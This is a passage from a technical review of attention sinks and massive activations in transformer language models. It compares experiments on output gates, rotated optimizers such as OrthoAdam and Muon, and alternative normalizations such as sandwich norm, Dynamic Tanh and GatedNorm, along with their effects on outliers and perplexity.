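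| Text length | No gate | Gate | No gate, after YaRN | Gate, after YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.89 | 90.56 | 82.90 | 88.13 |
| 32,000 | 79.50 | 79.77 | 37.94 | 72.88 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 37.51 | 66.60 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 31.65 | 58.82 |

Before YaRN, the two models scored nearly the same at 32,000 tokens, so the sink apparently did little harm within the trained range. After YaRN, the ordinary model lost more than half its score at that length, while the gated model lost about 7 points.

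Qiu and colleagues propose that the ordinary model depends on its sinks to adjust how it distributes attention, and that the sinks don't adapt when the position encoding suddenly changes. They don't test this directly. If they are right, the result resembles an ablation, because YaRN changes one part of a trained network. Another model with sinks might do just as well on long texts if it were trained on them.

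### Gates in a Llama-style model

Shangwen Sun and colleagues repeated the gating experiment in 2026 with their 7-billion-parameter baseline. They varied what the gate depends on more systematically, and their results are easier to interpret because perplexity hardly changed.

| Gate depends on | Gate values | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
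| Current hidden state | One per entry | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Current hidden state | One per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Current hidden state | One for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Nothing | One per entry | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Nothing | One per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Nothing | One for all heads | 10.2 | 44.3% | 1,797 |
| Position in the text | – | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Identity of the token | – | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

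Without a gate, about 471 of the model's 1,024 heads had a sink, compared with about 66 when each head had one gate value based on the current hidden state. Perplexity was the same to the precision given. This is probably the cleanest evidence from gates that next-token prediction doesn't require many sinks, even with softmax attention. The paper describes the sinks as entirely eliminated, which is slightly too strong.

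The two experiments agree on several details despite using different architectures, data and measures of the sink. In both, a gate shared by all heads removed most of the massive activation but left about two thirds of the sink. Gates that ignore the input roughly halved the largest activation and had much less effect on the sink. However, gating lowered the loss of Qiu and colleagues' mixture-of-experts model by 0.045 nats, enough to reduce a perplexity of 10.1 to about 9.7. The gains in their dense models were smaller at learning rates that suited both versions, and some would barely show in a perplexity rounded to one decimal place.

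In the two bottom rows of the table, a gate given only the token's position did no better than one given no input, and a gate given the token's identity but not the text before it did somewhat better. To remove most sinks, the gate had to depend on the hidden state, which also contains information about the context.

The effect may require a certain model size or amount of training, since Rizwan and colleagues did not reproduce it in models of about a million parameters.

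### The sink as an implicit gate

Shangwen Sun and colleagues conclude that a sink is itself a kind of gate, which the model learns because the architecture doesn't provide one. A little algebra makes this precise. If the first token's value vector is zero, the head's output for a later token $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \ge 2} a_{ij} v_j = (1 - a_{i1}) \sum_{j \ge 2} \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - a_{i1}}\, v_j$$

The sum on the right is what the head would output if the first token weren't there. The factor in front, $1 - a_{i1}$, lies between 0 and 1 and scales the whole output, as a gate does. A sink with 94.8% of the attention therefore acts as a gate with the value 0.052. The factor is specific to the head and depends on the current token's query, which fits the finding that only gates with both properties can replace most sinks.

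The same equivalence works in the other direction. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a language model with 11 billion active parameters and one gate value per head, rewrites the gate as part of the softmax. If $g_i$ is the number that goes into the sigmoid and $Z_i = \sum_m e^{s_{im}}$ is the usual softmax denominator, the gated weight on token $j$ is

$$\mathrm{sigmoid}(g_i)\,\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{Z_i} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{Z_i + e^{-g_i} Z_i}$$

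This has the same form as attention with a learned sink logit, except that the extra term in the denominator changes with the input. A gate value of 0.05 is equivalent to a phantom key that takes 95% of the attention. *Step 3.5 Flash* also reports that the gate consistently performed better than sink tokens that don't depend on the input.

A gated head without a sink can therefore compute the same output as an ungated head with one. Measurements from the mixture-of-experts model suggest that something like this happens. Qiu and colleagues found that the average size of the entries in the heads' outputs was 0.71 before the gate and 0.05 after it, which was close to the value in the model without a gate. So the gated model kept the heads' contributions small without a sink. A gate on every entry can also pass on half of a head's output and block the rest, which a sink can't do. The version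 with one value per head is a closer match to a sink, and it removed nearly as much of the sink as the gate on every entry did in both experiments.

### Gates in released models

Developers have since built output gates into some very large models, mainly for performance and stability. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next*, which announces a model with 80 billion parameters, says Alibaba adopted the gate because of the low rank of ordinary attention, and that the gate helps eliminate attention sinks and massive activations. The model also has larger heads, a different form of RMSNorm and weight decay on the normalization scales. Only a quarter of its layers use softmax attention, and the rest use linear attention, which compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size summary. According to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), Alibaba kept this combination from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8.

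So much changed at once in these models that the gate's own effect can't be isolated. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a more controlled comparison between versions trained on 200 billion tokens with and without an output gate. The gate raised the average benchmark score from 49.86 to 50.33. This suggests a modest gain, but confirming a difference this small would require training with several seeds.

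Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, is larger still, with 2.8 trillion parameters. The Kimi model card lists 69 layers of linear attention and 24 layers of gated softmax attention. According to the Kimi (2026) announcement, the gate improves "attention selectivity". Rizwan and colleagues point out that the K3 report gives benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks. So gated attention works in a model of this size, but K3 can't yet count as a counterexample, because some of its 24 softmax layers may still have sinks. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* says that Moonshot kept the gates in those layers in K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, but that each token there now attends to at most 2,048 selected positions.

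## Changing the optimizer

Changing the optimizer affects which function training finds but, unlike adding a gate, not which functions the network can compute. So if outliers disappear under a new optimizer and the model performs as well as before, neither the architecture nor the loss requires them. The main suspected cause is Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, usually used as AdamW. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists it as a primary source of activation outliers.

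### Why the axes matter to Adam

Each block of a transformer reads the residual stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. If we rotate every hidden state and adjust these matrices to match, the network still computes the same function. This also holds with normalization if it has a single learned scale rather than one per dimension, because rotation doesn't change a vector's length. The loss is therefore the same whether a large value is in one entry of the hidden state or spread over all $d$ entries.

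Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) respects this symmetry. It subtracts $\eta g$ from the weights, where $g$ is the gradient and $\eta$ the learning rate. Adam instead keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides one by the root of the other:

$$m_i \leftarrow \beta_1 m_i + (1-\beta_1)\,g_i, \qquad v_i \leftarrow \beta_2 v_i + (1-\beta_2)\,g_i^2, \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon}$$

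A correction for the starting values makes the first step almost exactly $\eta$ for every weight whose gradient isn't zero. Take two weights with the gradient (4, 3) and a learning rate of 0.1, then rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0):

| Amount subtracted | SGD | Adam, first step |
|---|---|---|
| In the original axes | (0.4, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.1) |
| In the rotated axes | (0.5, 0) | (0.1, 0) |
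| The rotated step, converted back | (0.4, 0.3) | (0.08, 0.06) |

The choice of axes makes no difference to SGD, but it changes the direction and length of Adam's step. Adam can therefore produce a structure that lines up with the axes even if nothing else in the setup favours them. The example doesn't explain why a few entries should become huge, because in the original axes Adam's step is more even than SGD's.

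### Eliminating other explanations

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) traced the alignment of a model's hidden states with the coordinate axes to the Adam optimizer by elimination. Their model had 200 million parameters and 1,280 hidden dimensions, and a typical layer had outliers in 20 to 60 of those dimensions. They measured alignment by kurtosis. The entries of a vector in a random direction look like draws from a normal distribution, so their kurtosis is about 3. The model's hidden states had a far higher kurtosis, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

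They first suspected LayerNorm, a relative of RMSNorm that also subtracts the mean and has a learned scale for each dimension. A model retrained with a single scale and no subtraction performed the same, and its outliers were at least as strong.

The researchers next considered rounding error. Computers lose precision when they add large and small numbers, so a network might benefit from keeping large values in their own dimensions. But rotating the trained model changed its loss, about 3.02, by less than a new seed would. To test whether rounding mattered during training, the researchers trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. One model used the same rotation throughout, and the other used a different rotation for each read and write by a block. Both performed like the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly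 3.

The shared rotation only moved the outliers, which were just as strong in the coordinates that the blocks used for their computations. With independent rotations, only slight outliers remained even in those coordinates, so the blocks seem to need common axes to build large ones. However, kurtosis can't detect a huge vector that isn't aligned with any axis, so the experiment shows that the alignment is unnecessary, but not that the hidden states lost their unusual size.

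Adam was the strongest remaining candidate among the operations that depend on the axes. Elhage and colleagues blamed it only provisionally, because they had not trained with another optimizer. A later test replaced Adam with SGD in a 12-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with SGD, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *S2D* (2026) cites this contrast as evidence that extreme outliers are artifacts of optimization.

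### Model size or training settings

Dettmers and colleagues had linked outliers to scale because simple 8-bit storage began to fail at 6.7 billion parameters. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) tested whether size was the cause. They trained models with 6 billion parameters and the same architecture, varying weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), limits on the gradient and the 16-bit number format. Then they measured how much accuracy the models lost in 8 bits.

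The conversion reduced accuracy by 0.09% with a weight decay of 0.1 and by 1.36% with 0.001. Training in fp16, which has a narrower range than bf16, also did harm. In an example layer, it made the rounding error of the attention inputs 6.9 times as large. All the variants had similar accuracy before the conversion, except one with extreme dropout.

The group then trained a 52-billion-parameter model with the best settings. Running it in 8 bits reduced its accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.01%, compared with about 42% for OPT-66B, a Meta model of similar size. All of these models used AdamW, so neither size nor Adam makes harmful outliers inevitable.

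The evidence about the outliers themselves is less direct. Ahmadian and colleagues found that the usual cutoff for an outlier dimension was too high for their models, and adjusted versions of the outlier count didn't clearly correlate with the damage.

### Running Adam in rotated coordinates

If Adam's axes cause the alignment, running Adam in other axes should prevent it. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) tested this with SOAP, which rotates the gradient, applies AdamW and rotates the step back. SOAP derives the rotation from the gradients and updates it during training. The paper also tested a rotated version of AdaFactor, another optimizer with separate step sizes. In a model with 130 million parameters, both rotated optimizers produced much smaller outliers than their unrotated versions.

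They then combined optimizers and architectures in a small OPT model. Their version of kurtosis first averages the size of each dimension over all tokens, so it is 1 when all dimensions are equally large.

| Architecture | Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | AdamW | 15.40 | 61.4 |
| Standard | SOAP | 14.80 | 5.1 |
| Gated attention | AdamW | 14.99 | 28.8 |
| Gated attention | SOAP | 14.65 | 16.7 |
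| Outlier Protected | AdamW | 14.96 | 12.0 |
| Outlier Protected | SOAP | 14.71 | 1.2 |

In the standard architecture, SOAP removed most of the outliers and improved perplexity, so poor training can't explain the reduction. The group designed the Outlier Protected block, which drops the normalization before each block, scales down what the block adds to the residual stream, and normalizes queries and keys to keep attention stable. With AdamW, it matched a standard model's perplexity at 1.2 billion parameters (13.9 for both).

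The gate's effect depended heavily on the training settings. With the original settings, the gated model had a kurtosis of 4.5. Removing dropout raised this to 28.8 and improved perplexity from 15.63 to 15.08. Comparing gated and ungated models under only one set of training settings can therefore be misleading about what the gate does.

He and colleagues also derived an equation that shows how architecture and optimizer can both matter. Let $X$ contain the hidden states of $n$ tokens, one per row, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. If $K$ is their version of kurtosis, then

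$$n^2 d\,K + \sum_{i \ne j} (X^\top X)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} (XX^\top)_{\alpha\beta}^2$$

The right side is large when different tokens have similar hidden states, and rotating the axes doesn't change it. The left side divides the same total between outliers and correlations among dimensions. Suppose every token has the two-dimensional hidden state $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$. Then $K$ is 2 and there are no correlations. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, every hidden state becomes $(1, 1)$, $K$ falls to 1, and the correlations make up the difference. An architecture that makes tokens more alike therefore raises the total, and the optimizer can influence how much of it is outliers. In one 1.2-billion-parameter model, the layer with the largest outliers also had the most similar tokens.

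### The optimizer and the first token

Kaul and colleagues built a simpler rotated optimizer, OrthoAdam. Each set of weights gets its own random rotation, which stays fixed throughout training. Adam computes its averages in the rotated coordinates, and OrthoAdam then rotates the step back. They tested it with and without softmax plus one, in two models with 130 million parameters:

| Model | Softmax | Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
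|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ordinary | Adam | 22.9 | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| GPT-2 | Plus one | Adam | 22.7 | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| GPT-2 | Ordinary | OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 446.4 | 20.2 |
| GPT-2 | Plus one | OrthoAdam | 22.8 | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| Llama 2 | Ordinary | Adam | 17.4 | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Llama 2 | Plus one | Adam | 17.2 | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| Llama 2 | Ordinary | OrthoAdam | 17.4 | 435.8 | 169.5 |
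| Llama 2 | Plus one | OrthoAdam | 17.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

In GPT-2, OrthoAdam alone removed most of the outliers at ordinary tokens but few at the first token. The sink weakened only a little, with the first token ranking highest in 42% of cases, down from 53%. Kaul and colleagues conclude that sinks and outliers are unrelated and need separate solutions. The Llama results don't fit this conclusion well, because OrthoAdam had no effect there until the softmax changed too.

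Normalization also matters, because a separate scale for each dimension distinguishes the coordinate axes regardless of the optimizer. In shorter GPT-2 runs with softmax plus one, OrthoAdam reduced kurtosis to 3.0 when normalization had a single scale. With a scale for each dimension, kurtosis was 380.9, higher than the 230.4 that Adam produced in the same architecture.

These experiments also help show whether the large values disappear or only point in another direction, which kurtosis could not determine. In a GPT-2 model with 1.4 billion parameters, OrthoAdam and softmax plus one together cut the first token's largest activation from 56,798 to 182, averaged over layers. Spreading one entry over $d$ dimensions shrinks it by a factor of at most $\sqrt{d}$. Rotation alone would therefore need about 97,000 dimensions to do this, more than the model has, so the hidden states must have become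 smaller.

### Muon

*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a larger training run with the optimizer Muon. Muon treats the gradient $G$ of each weight matrix as a whole. $G$ factors into $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ contain directions and $\Sigma$ contains their strengths. Muon uses $UV^\top$ as the step, which gives every direction the same strength. Rotating the gradient rotates the step in the same way, so Muon doesn't favor any axis.

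Yet Muon alone hardly helped. In Llama-style models with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and 1,575 with Muon. This may be partly because Adam still trained the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into vectors. The full recipe also used normalization with a single scale and added a learned matrix after the embeddings to spread out outliers. With Muon and only one of these changes, excess kurtosis was 67 or 703, depending on the change. With both, it fell to 0.04, and perplexity was 11.2, compared with 11.4 for the Adam model.

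The outliers were still absent when the group trained a model with the full recipe on a trillion tokens. This is a good counterexample to the claim that language models of this size require outliers, but it doesn't establish that Adam causes them. The comparison lacks a model trained with Adam and both additions, which might also have been free of outliers. In 2026, Qiu and colleagues got much smaller activations with Adam by changing only the architecture.

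Attention sinks persisted in the outlier-free model. In its sink heads, the large values in the queries and keys were spread over many dimensions instead of a few. The persistence of the sinks agrees with Guo and colleagues' result on an artificial task, where SGD removed the large hidden state but left the sink.

*Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison, training models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and using six optimizers at most sizes. It measured outliers by the ratio of the largest value to the median. Models trained with Muon had the lowest ratio, and those trained with Shampoo, a close relative of SOAP, had the highest. The Shampoo result seems to contradict the earlier result with rotated AdaFactor, which is similar to Shampoo. However, *Beyond Outliers* measured the ratio near the network's output, whereas the OPT kurtosis figures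 are averages over layers, and the architectures also differed.

Fewer outliers also didn't mean less damage from compression. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one trained with Shampoo and the other with Muon, had the same loss before conversion to 4 bits, but afterward the Shampoo model scored 63.9% on average and the Muon model 47.8%. Vlassis and colleagues traced this difference mainly to how strongly each network amplifies errors from earlier layers. A researcher who uses compression damage to estimate outliers could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about a new optimizer.

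### When the new optimizer trains worse

A poorly trained model may lack a structure because it hasn't learned enough to form it. Dettmers and colleagues found that the number of outlier dimensions correlated more closely with perplexity than with model size, and that models with lower perplexity had more of them. An optimizer that trains badly could therefore appear to prevent outliers.

Shangwen Sun and colleagues show how large this effect can be for sinks. They kept the architecture and AdamW the same and changed one training setting of their 7-billion-parameter baseline at a time:

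| Setting | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (learning rate 0.0003) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Learning rate 0.000075 | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| Learning rate 0.00015 | 10.7 | 31.8% | 2,251 |
| Learning rate 0.0006 | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
| Learning rate 0.0012 | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |
| No decay of the learning rate | 10.7 | 56.8% | 2,870 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
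| $\beta_2$ of 0.999 instead of 0.95 | 10.7 | 20.9% | 1,855 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

The lowest learning rate removed more than half of the sinks, but the loss also rose by 0.16 nats, over twice the improvement the baseline got from doubling its training data. This model therefore doesn't show that a lower learning rate makes sinks unnecessary.

Shangwen Sun and colleagues call the sink ratio a proxy for "optimization health". That holds for most of the table, but three models trained with the same optimizer have the same perplexity, 10.7, and sink ratios of 20.9%, 31.8% and 56.8%. A moderate change in the sink ratio after a switch from AdamW to another optimizer could therefore come from the new optimizer's settings rather than from how it works.

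The size of the largest activation tracked performance even less closely. It more than tripled without weight decay, although the model got worse, and it halved with twice the data. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) instead attributes the growth of massive activations to weight decay, so the role of weight decay is still unclear.

### Retuning and matching

A fair test tunes each optimizer separately. The same learning rate produces different step sizes in Adam and SGD, because Adam largely cancels out the size of the gradient and SGD doesn't. Vlassis and colleagues tuned each optimizer's settings other than the learning rate on their smallest model, then tried eight learning rates per optimizer for models of up to 760 million parameters. Settings should be chosen by loss alone. If the sink ratio also influences the choice, researchers can select the settings that give the result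 they hope for.

After tuning, the optimizers can be compared at equal steps or at equal loss. At equal steps, both get the same number of updates on the same amount of data, which shows whether the new one is a practical replacement. At equal loss, the slower one trains until it catches up, which shows whether equally good models need the structure. Kaul and colleagues' GPT-2 runs with softmax plus one happen to allow both comparisons. The kurtosis figures for the longer Adam and OrthoAdam runs exclude the first token.

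| Optimizer | Steps | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 40,000 | 26.6 | 140 |
| SGD with momentum | 320,000 | 25.3 | 5 |
| Adam | 320,000 | 22.7 | 144 |
| OrthoAdam | 320,000 | 22.8 | 7 |

SGD with momentum, which averages the gradient over recent steps, did slightly better than the short Adam run and had almost no outliers. So a model can reach that level of performance without outliers. But after the same number of steps, SGD is 0.11 nats behind Adam, so the SGD result doesn't show whether Adam's better performance requires outliers. The evidence on that question comes from OrthoAdam, which is only about 0.004 nats behind Adam, or at most 0.009 allowing for rounding.

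The reverse approach, stopping the faster optimizer early, takes less compute, but it may leave both models below the original claim's standard for a good model. It also compares an unfinished run with a finished one. Most training runs reduce the learning rate towards the end, and the baseline without this reduction had a sink ratio of 56.8% instead of 46.0%. A short run with a complete learning-rate schedule avoids this mismatch.

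Sometimes the slower optimizer can't reach the baseline's loss within the available training budget. In a 7-billion-parameter model, He and colleagues raised Adam's $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$, which shrinks the updates to weights with small gradients. Peak kurtosis fell from over 600 to under 10, but the loss fell much more slowly, so that run alone can't show whether the larger $\epsilon$ or undertraining lowered the kurtosis. The Outlier Protected model is the better counterexample because its peak kurtosis also stayed under 10 and its loss stayed close to the baseline's, although it was trained on only 6 billion tokens.

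Equal loss on familiar data doesn't guarantee that two optimizers have found equally good solutions. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) trained small transformers on a task with "skips" of 1, 2, 3, −2 and −3, then tested them on an unseen skip of −1. The models trained with SGD generalized to it, while those trained with Muon did not.

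## Changing the normalization

Two papers from early 2026 changed how language models normalize their hidden states and reached seemingly opposite conclusions about the outliers. Shangwen Sun and colleagues call massive activations an artifact of the usual design. Qiu and colleagues, in their January paper on attention and residual sinks, argue that outliers "are not mere artifacts but have functional roles". The experiments removed different things and put different things in their place, which explains much of the disagreement. However, both groups also replaced RMSNorm with Dynamic Tanh, and one found no harm to performance while the other found a great deal.

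### Three ways to normalize

The usual arrangement, in which each block normalizes only its input, is called pre-norm. Sandwich normalization also normalizes the block's output:

$$h \leftarrow h + N(F(N(h)))$$

Here $N$ is RMSNorm, $N(h) = \gamma \odot h/\mathrm{rms}(h)$, where $\gamma$ is the vector of learned scales and $\mathrm{rms}(h) = \lVert h\rVert/\sqrt{d}$ is the root mean square of the $d$ entries of $h$.

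Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, proposed replacing each normalization step with Dynamic Tanh:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(h) = \gamma \odot \tanh(\alpha h) + \beta$$

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, $\alpha$ is a single learned number, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors. Zhu and colleagues had plotted the outputs of normalization layers against their inputs and found S-shaped curves much like tanh. About 99% of the points lay on the nearly straight middle part of the curves, and the layers compressed the extreme values.

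RMSNorm and Dynamic Tanh differ in what one huge entry does to the others. Take a hidden state with 4,096 entries, all of them 1 or −1 except for one that grows. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and no learned scales, the sizes are:

| Largest entry | Largest after RMSNorm | Others after RMSNorm | Largest after Dynamic Tanh | Others after Dynamic Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 53.9 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
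| 1,000 | 63.9 | 0.064 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| 3,818 | 64.0 | 0.017 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

As the huge entry grows, its value after RMSNorm soon levels off near $\sqrt{4096} = 64$, but the normalized values of the other entries keep shrinking. Dynamic Tanh transforms each entry independently, so a huge entry does not shrink the others.

Sandwich normalization keeps this property of RMSNorm but makes huge entries harder to produce. Before the learned scale is applied, no entry of a block's output can exceed 64 in a model of this width, so a single block can't add a value in the thousands unless its learned scale is very large.

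### Smaller activations at the same perplexity

Shangwen Sun and colleagues retrained their 7-billion-parameter baseline with three other normalizations:

| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

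All three changes shrank the largest activation by at least 86%, and none raised perplexity. Sandwich normalization lowered the loss by about 0.03 nats, half as much as doubling the training data did. The sinks remained after all three changes, and in the Dynamic Tanh model the first token was still the sink, although it no longer had the huge values that normally give it a nearly constant key.

The group concludes that massive activations arise because pre-norm lets large values accumulate, and that models use them to form sinks but don't need them. The table supports this well for a 7-billion-parameter model, because the sandwich model's perplexity would have to be off by several rounding steps to be worse than the baseline's.

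Their explanation of the third row is less secure. When they normalized only the queries and keys, the largest activation fell from 520 to 92, which they take as confirmation that models develop outliers mainly to influence queries and keys. But this change also means that the feed-forward blocks and value vectors receive the residual stream without normalization. A huge entry would reach them at full size, and that alone could keep such entries from developing during training.

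### How an outlier can be useful

Qiu and colleagues start from the effect in the RMSNorm columns above, where one entry can shrink all the others. A network can use that entry to control how strongly the rest of a token's hidden state reaches the next block, which they call outlier-driven rescaling. The idea also applies to attention sinks, because a high score for one token shrinks the softmax weights of all the others.

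On this account, the large entry should have little influence of its own after normalization. The learned scales of RMSNorm fit this prediction. In a mixture-of-experts model with 24.6 billion parameters, dimension 304 was large at nearly every token. Most learned scales in that model were close to 1, but the scale for dimension 304 was as low as 0.004. A scale that small would reduce the outlier in the example above from 63.9 after normalization to 0.26. The small value vectors of sink tokens have a similar effect in attention.

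Qiu and colleagues also prove a bound on the size of what is left. Let $r$ be the outlier's absolute value divided by the length of the hidden state, let $\gamma_{\max}$ be the largest learned scale, and let the outlier's own scale be at most $\varepsilon\gamma_{\max}$. Then

$$\mathrm{rms}(N(h)) \le \gamma_{\max}\sqrt{(1 - r^2) + \varepsilon^2 r^2}$$

With $\gamma_{\max} = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.004$, an outlier of 100 in the example gives $r = 0.842$ and a bound of 0.54. An outlier of 1,000 gives $r = 0.998$ and a bound of 0.064. The network can therefore shrink the whole normalized vector by making a single entry larger. Retraining can test whether training needs outliers to do this.

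### Removing outliers with and without a replacement

The group trained many variants of a 2-billion-parameter model, each on 120 billion tokens. When a change added parameters, they narrowed the feed-forward blocks to compensate. Some of the models also had gated attention, which already weakens sinks and massive activations.

| Change | Gated attention | Largest activation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
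| None | No | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Clip activations at 100 | No | – | Training diverged |
| Clip activations at 1,000 | No | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| None | Yes | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Clip activations at 1,000 | Yes | 1,000 | 1.958 |
| Clip activations at 10 | Yes | 10 | 1.960 |
| Learned vector before RMSNorm | Yes | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gate after RMSNorm | Yes | 430 | 1.951 |

Clipping caps every value in the residual stream at a threshold, which removes the outliers without giving the network a substitute. In the ordinary model, a threshold of 100 made training diverge early, and a threshold of 1,000 caused frequent loss spikes and raised the final loss by 0.006. Unlike in ablation, the network trains with clipping from the start, yet it still can't fully adapt. However, the clipped models all used the baseline's learning rate of 0.0043, so a clipped model might still train with a lower one.

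With gated attention, even a threshold of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. The resulting loss of 1.960 was slightly lower than that of the ordinary model, whose largest activation was 6,000. So a transformer of this size can have no activation above 10 and still perform as well as the ordinary model, provided its attention heads have gates.

The learned vector, which the paper calls PreAffine, multiplies the hidden state just before normalization:

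$$N(\lambda \odot h)$$

If $\lambda$ is 10 in some dimension, an ordinary value of 10 there becomes 100 inside RMSNorm and shrinks the other entries accordingly. PreAffine therefore moves much of the outlier into the weights, so the residual stream no longer has to carry it, but RMSNorm still computes with an outlier. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, $\lambda$ reached 7.19 in one dimension, where the scale after normalization was only 0.06. The model's outliers surged during the first tenth of training and then faded, perhaps because $\lambda$ needed time to grow.

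A gate after RMSNorm, or GatedNorm, supplies the rescaling directly. If $y$ is the normalized hidden state, the block instead receives

$$y' = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(W_{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{swish}(W_{\text{down}}\,y)\big) \odot y$$

where swish is the same function as SiLU. The matrices pass through only 16 dimensions, so the gates add just 3.7 million parameters to the 2-billion-parameter model. In the larger model, the learned scale farthest from 1 was now 0.73 instead of 0.004, which suggests that the network had stopped creating large entries only to suppress them afterwards. The average benchmark score rose from 52.7 to 54.8.

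The improvements in loss, 0.003 for the vector and 0.006 for the gate, are small enough that a new seed might reverse them. The safer conclusion is that neither replacement did harm. Losing the outliers also doesn't seem to have improved performance. A gate with one value per token shrank the outlier dimensions about as much as the gate with one value per entry, but its performance stayed close to the baseline.

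### A feed-forward block that does worse until the model has gates

The choice of feed-forward block gives a second example of a change whose effect depends on what else the model contains. Most current models use SwiGLU, which multiplies two projections of its input:

$$W_{\text{down}}\big((W_{\text{up}}x) \odot \mathrm{swish}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{swish}(z) = z\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$$

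For large positive $z$, swish($z$) is almost equal to $z$, so two projections of 30 give a product of about 900. An older version, GLU, uses the sigmoid in place of swish. The sigmoid never exceeds 1, so the same projections give about 30. Qiu and colleagues trained both versions in four setups:

| Rest of the model | SwiGLU: largest activation | GLU: largest activation | SwiGLU: loss | GLU: loss |
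|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6,000 | 1,300 | 1.964 | 1.975 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 800 | 1.957 | 1.955 |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 640 | 150 | 1.954 | 1.952 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 280 | 1.951 | 1.948 |

GLU is worse than SwiGLU by 0.011 in the ordinary model, but level with it or slightly ahead in each of the other three setups. Qiu and colleagues infer that SwiGLU's usual advantage comes mainly from making outliers easy to produce, and that the advantage disappears when the network has another way to rescale. A researcher who tested only the ordinary model could reasonably conclude that large activations help performance.

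The reversal fits this explanation, although a swing of 0.013 between single runs is not conclusive. Outliers can form without SwiGLU's multiplication. When Shangwen Sun and colleagues replaced SwiGLU with an older two-layer block that has no such product, perplexity stayed at 10.1, the largest activation was 3,369, and the sink ratio rose to 69.3%.

### How outliers can be both artifacts and functional

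A structure can be both an "artifact" and "functional", because it can be useful in one architecture and unnecessary in another that does the same work differently. Shangwen Sun and colleagues ask whether a good language model has to have massive activations, and their sandwich model shows that it doesn't. Qiu and colleagues ask what outliers do in a model that has them, and the clipping runs suggest that the outliers help to stabilize training.

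Clipping outliers in an ordinary model tests whether the network can work without them when it has no added means of rescaling. GatedNorm adds such a means, so it tests whether the network needs outliers in particular. A network can therefore fail with clipping but work with GatedNorm, which is roughly what happened in these experiments.

Sandwich normalization is also compatible with outlier-driven rescaling, because each block still applies RMSNorm to its input. In the example with 4,096 entries, an outlier of 520 would shrink the others to 0.12. The sandwich model could therefore still be using smaller outliers to rescale. Shangwen Sun and colleagues measured the largest activation but not the outlier dimensions that are raised across most tokens, so their results provide little evidence about whether those dimensions disappeared.

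Neither paper establishes that rescaling is the only function of outliers. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* examines another possible function, which is limiting the gradient at attention sinks. RMSNorm divides the gradient by the same root mean square that it divides the hidden state by. Every later token can attend to a sink, so gradients from all of them accumulate there, and large values at the sink reduce the total by raising the root mean square. In the paper's ablations of individual large entries, the gradient times the root mean square stayed nearly constant, as this account predicts. Zeroing the massive activation itself changed the root mean square by only about 5%, so the effect came from several large entries together.

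The paper also describes an experiment in which other researchers damped the gradients flowing through the value vectors. Massive activations shrank, but the sinks remained. GatedNorm can't separate the two explanations, because a gate near zero reduces both the values in the forward pass and the gradients in the backward pass.

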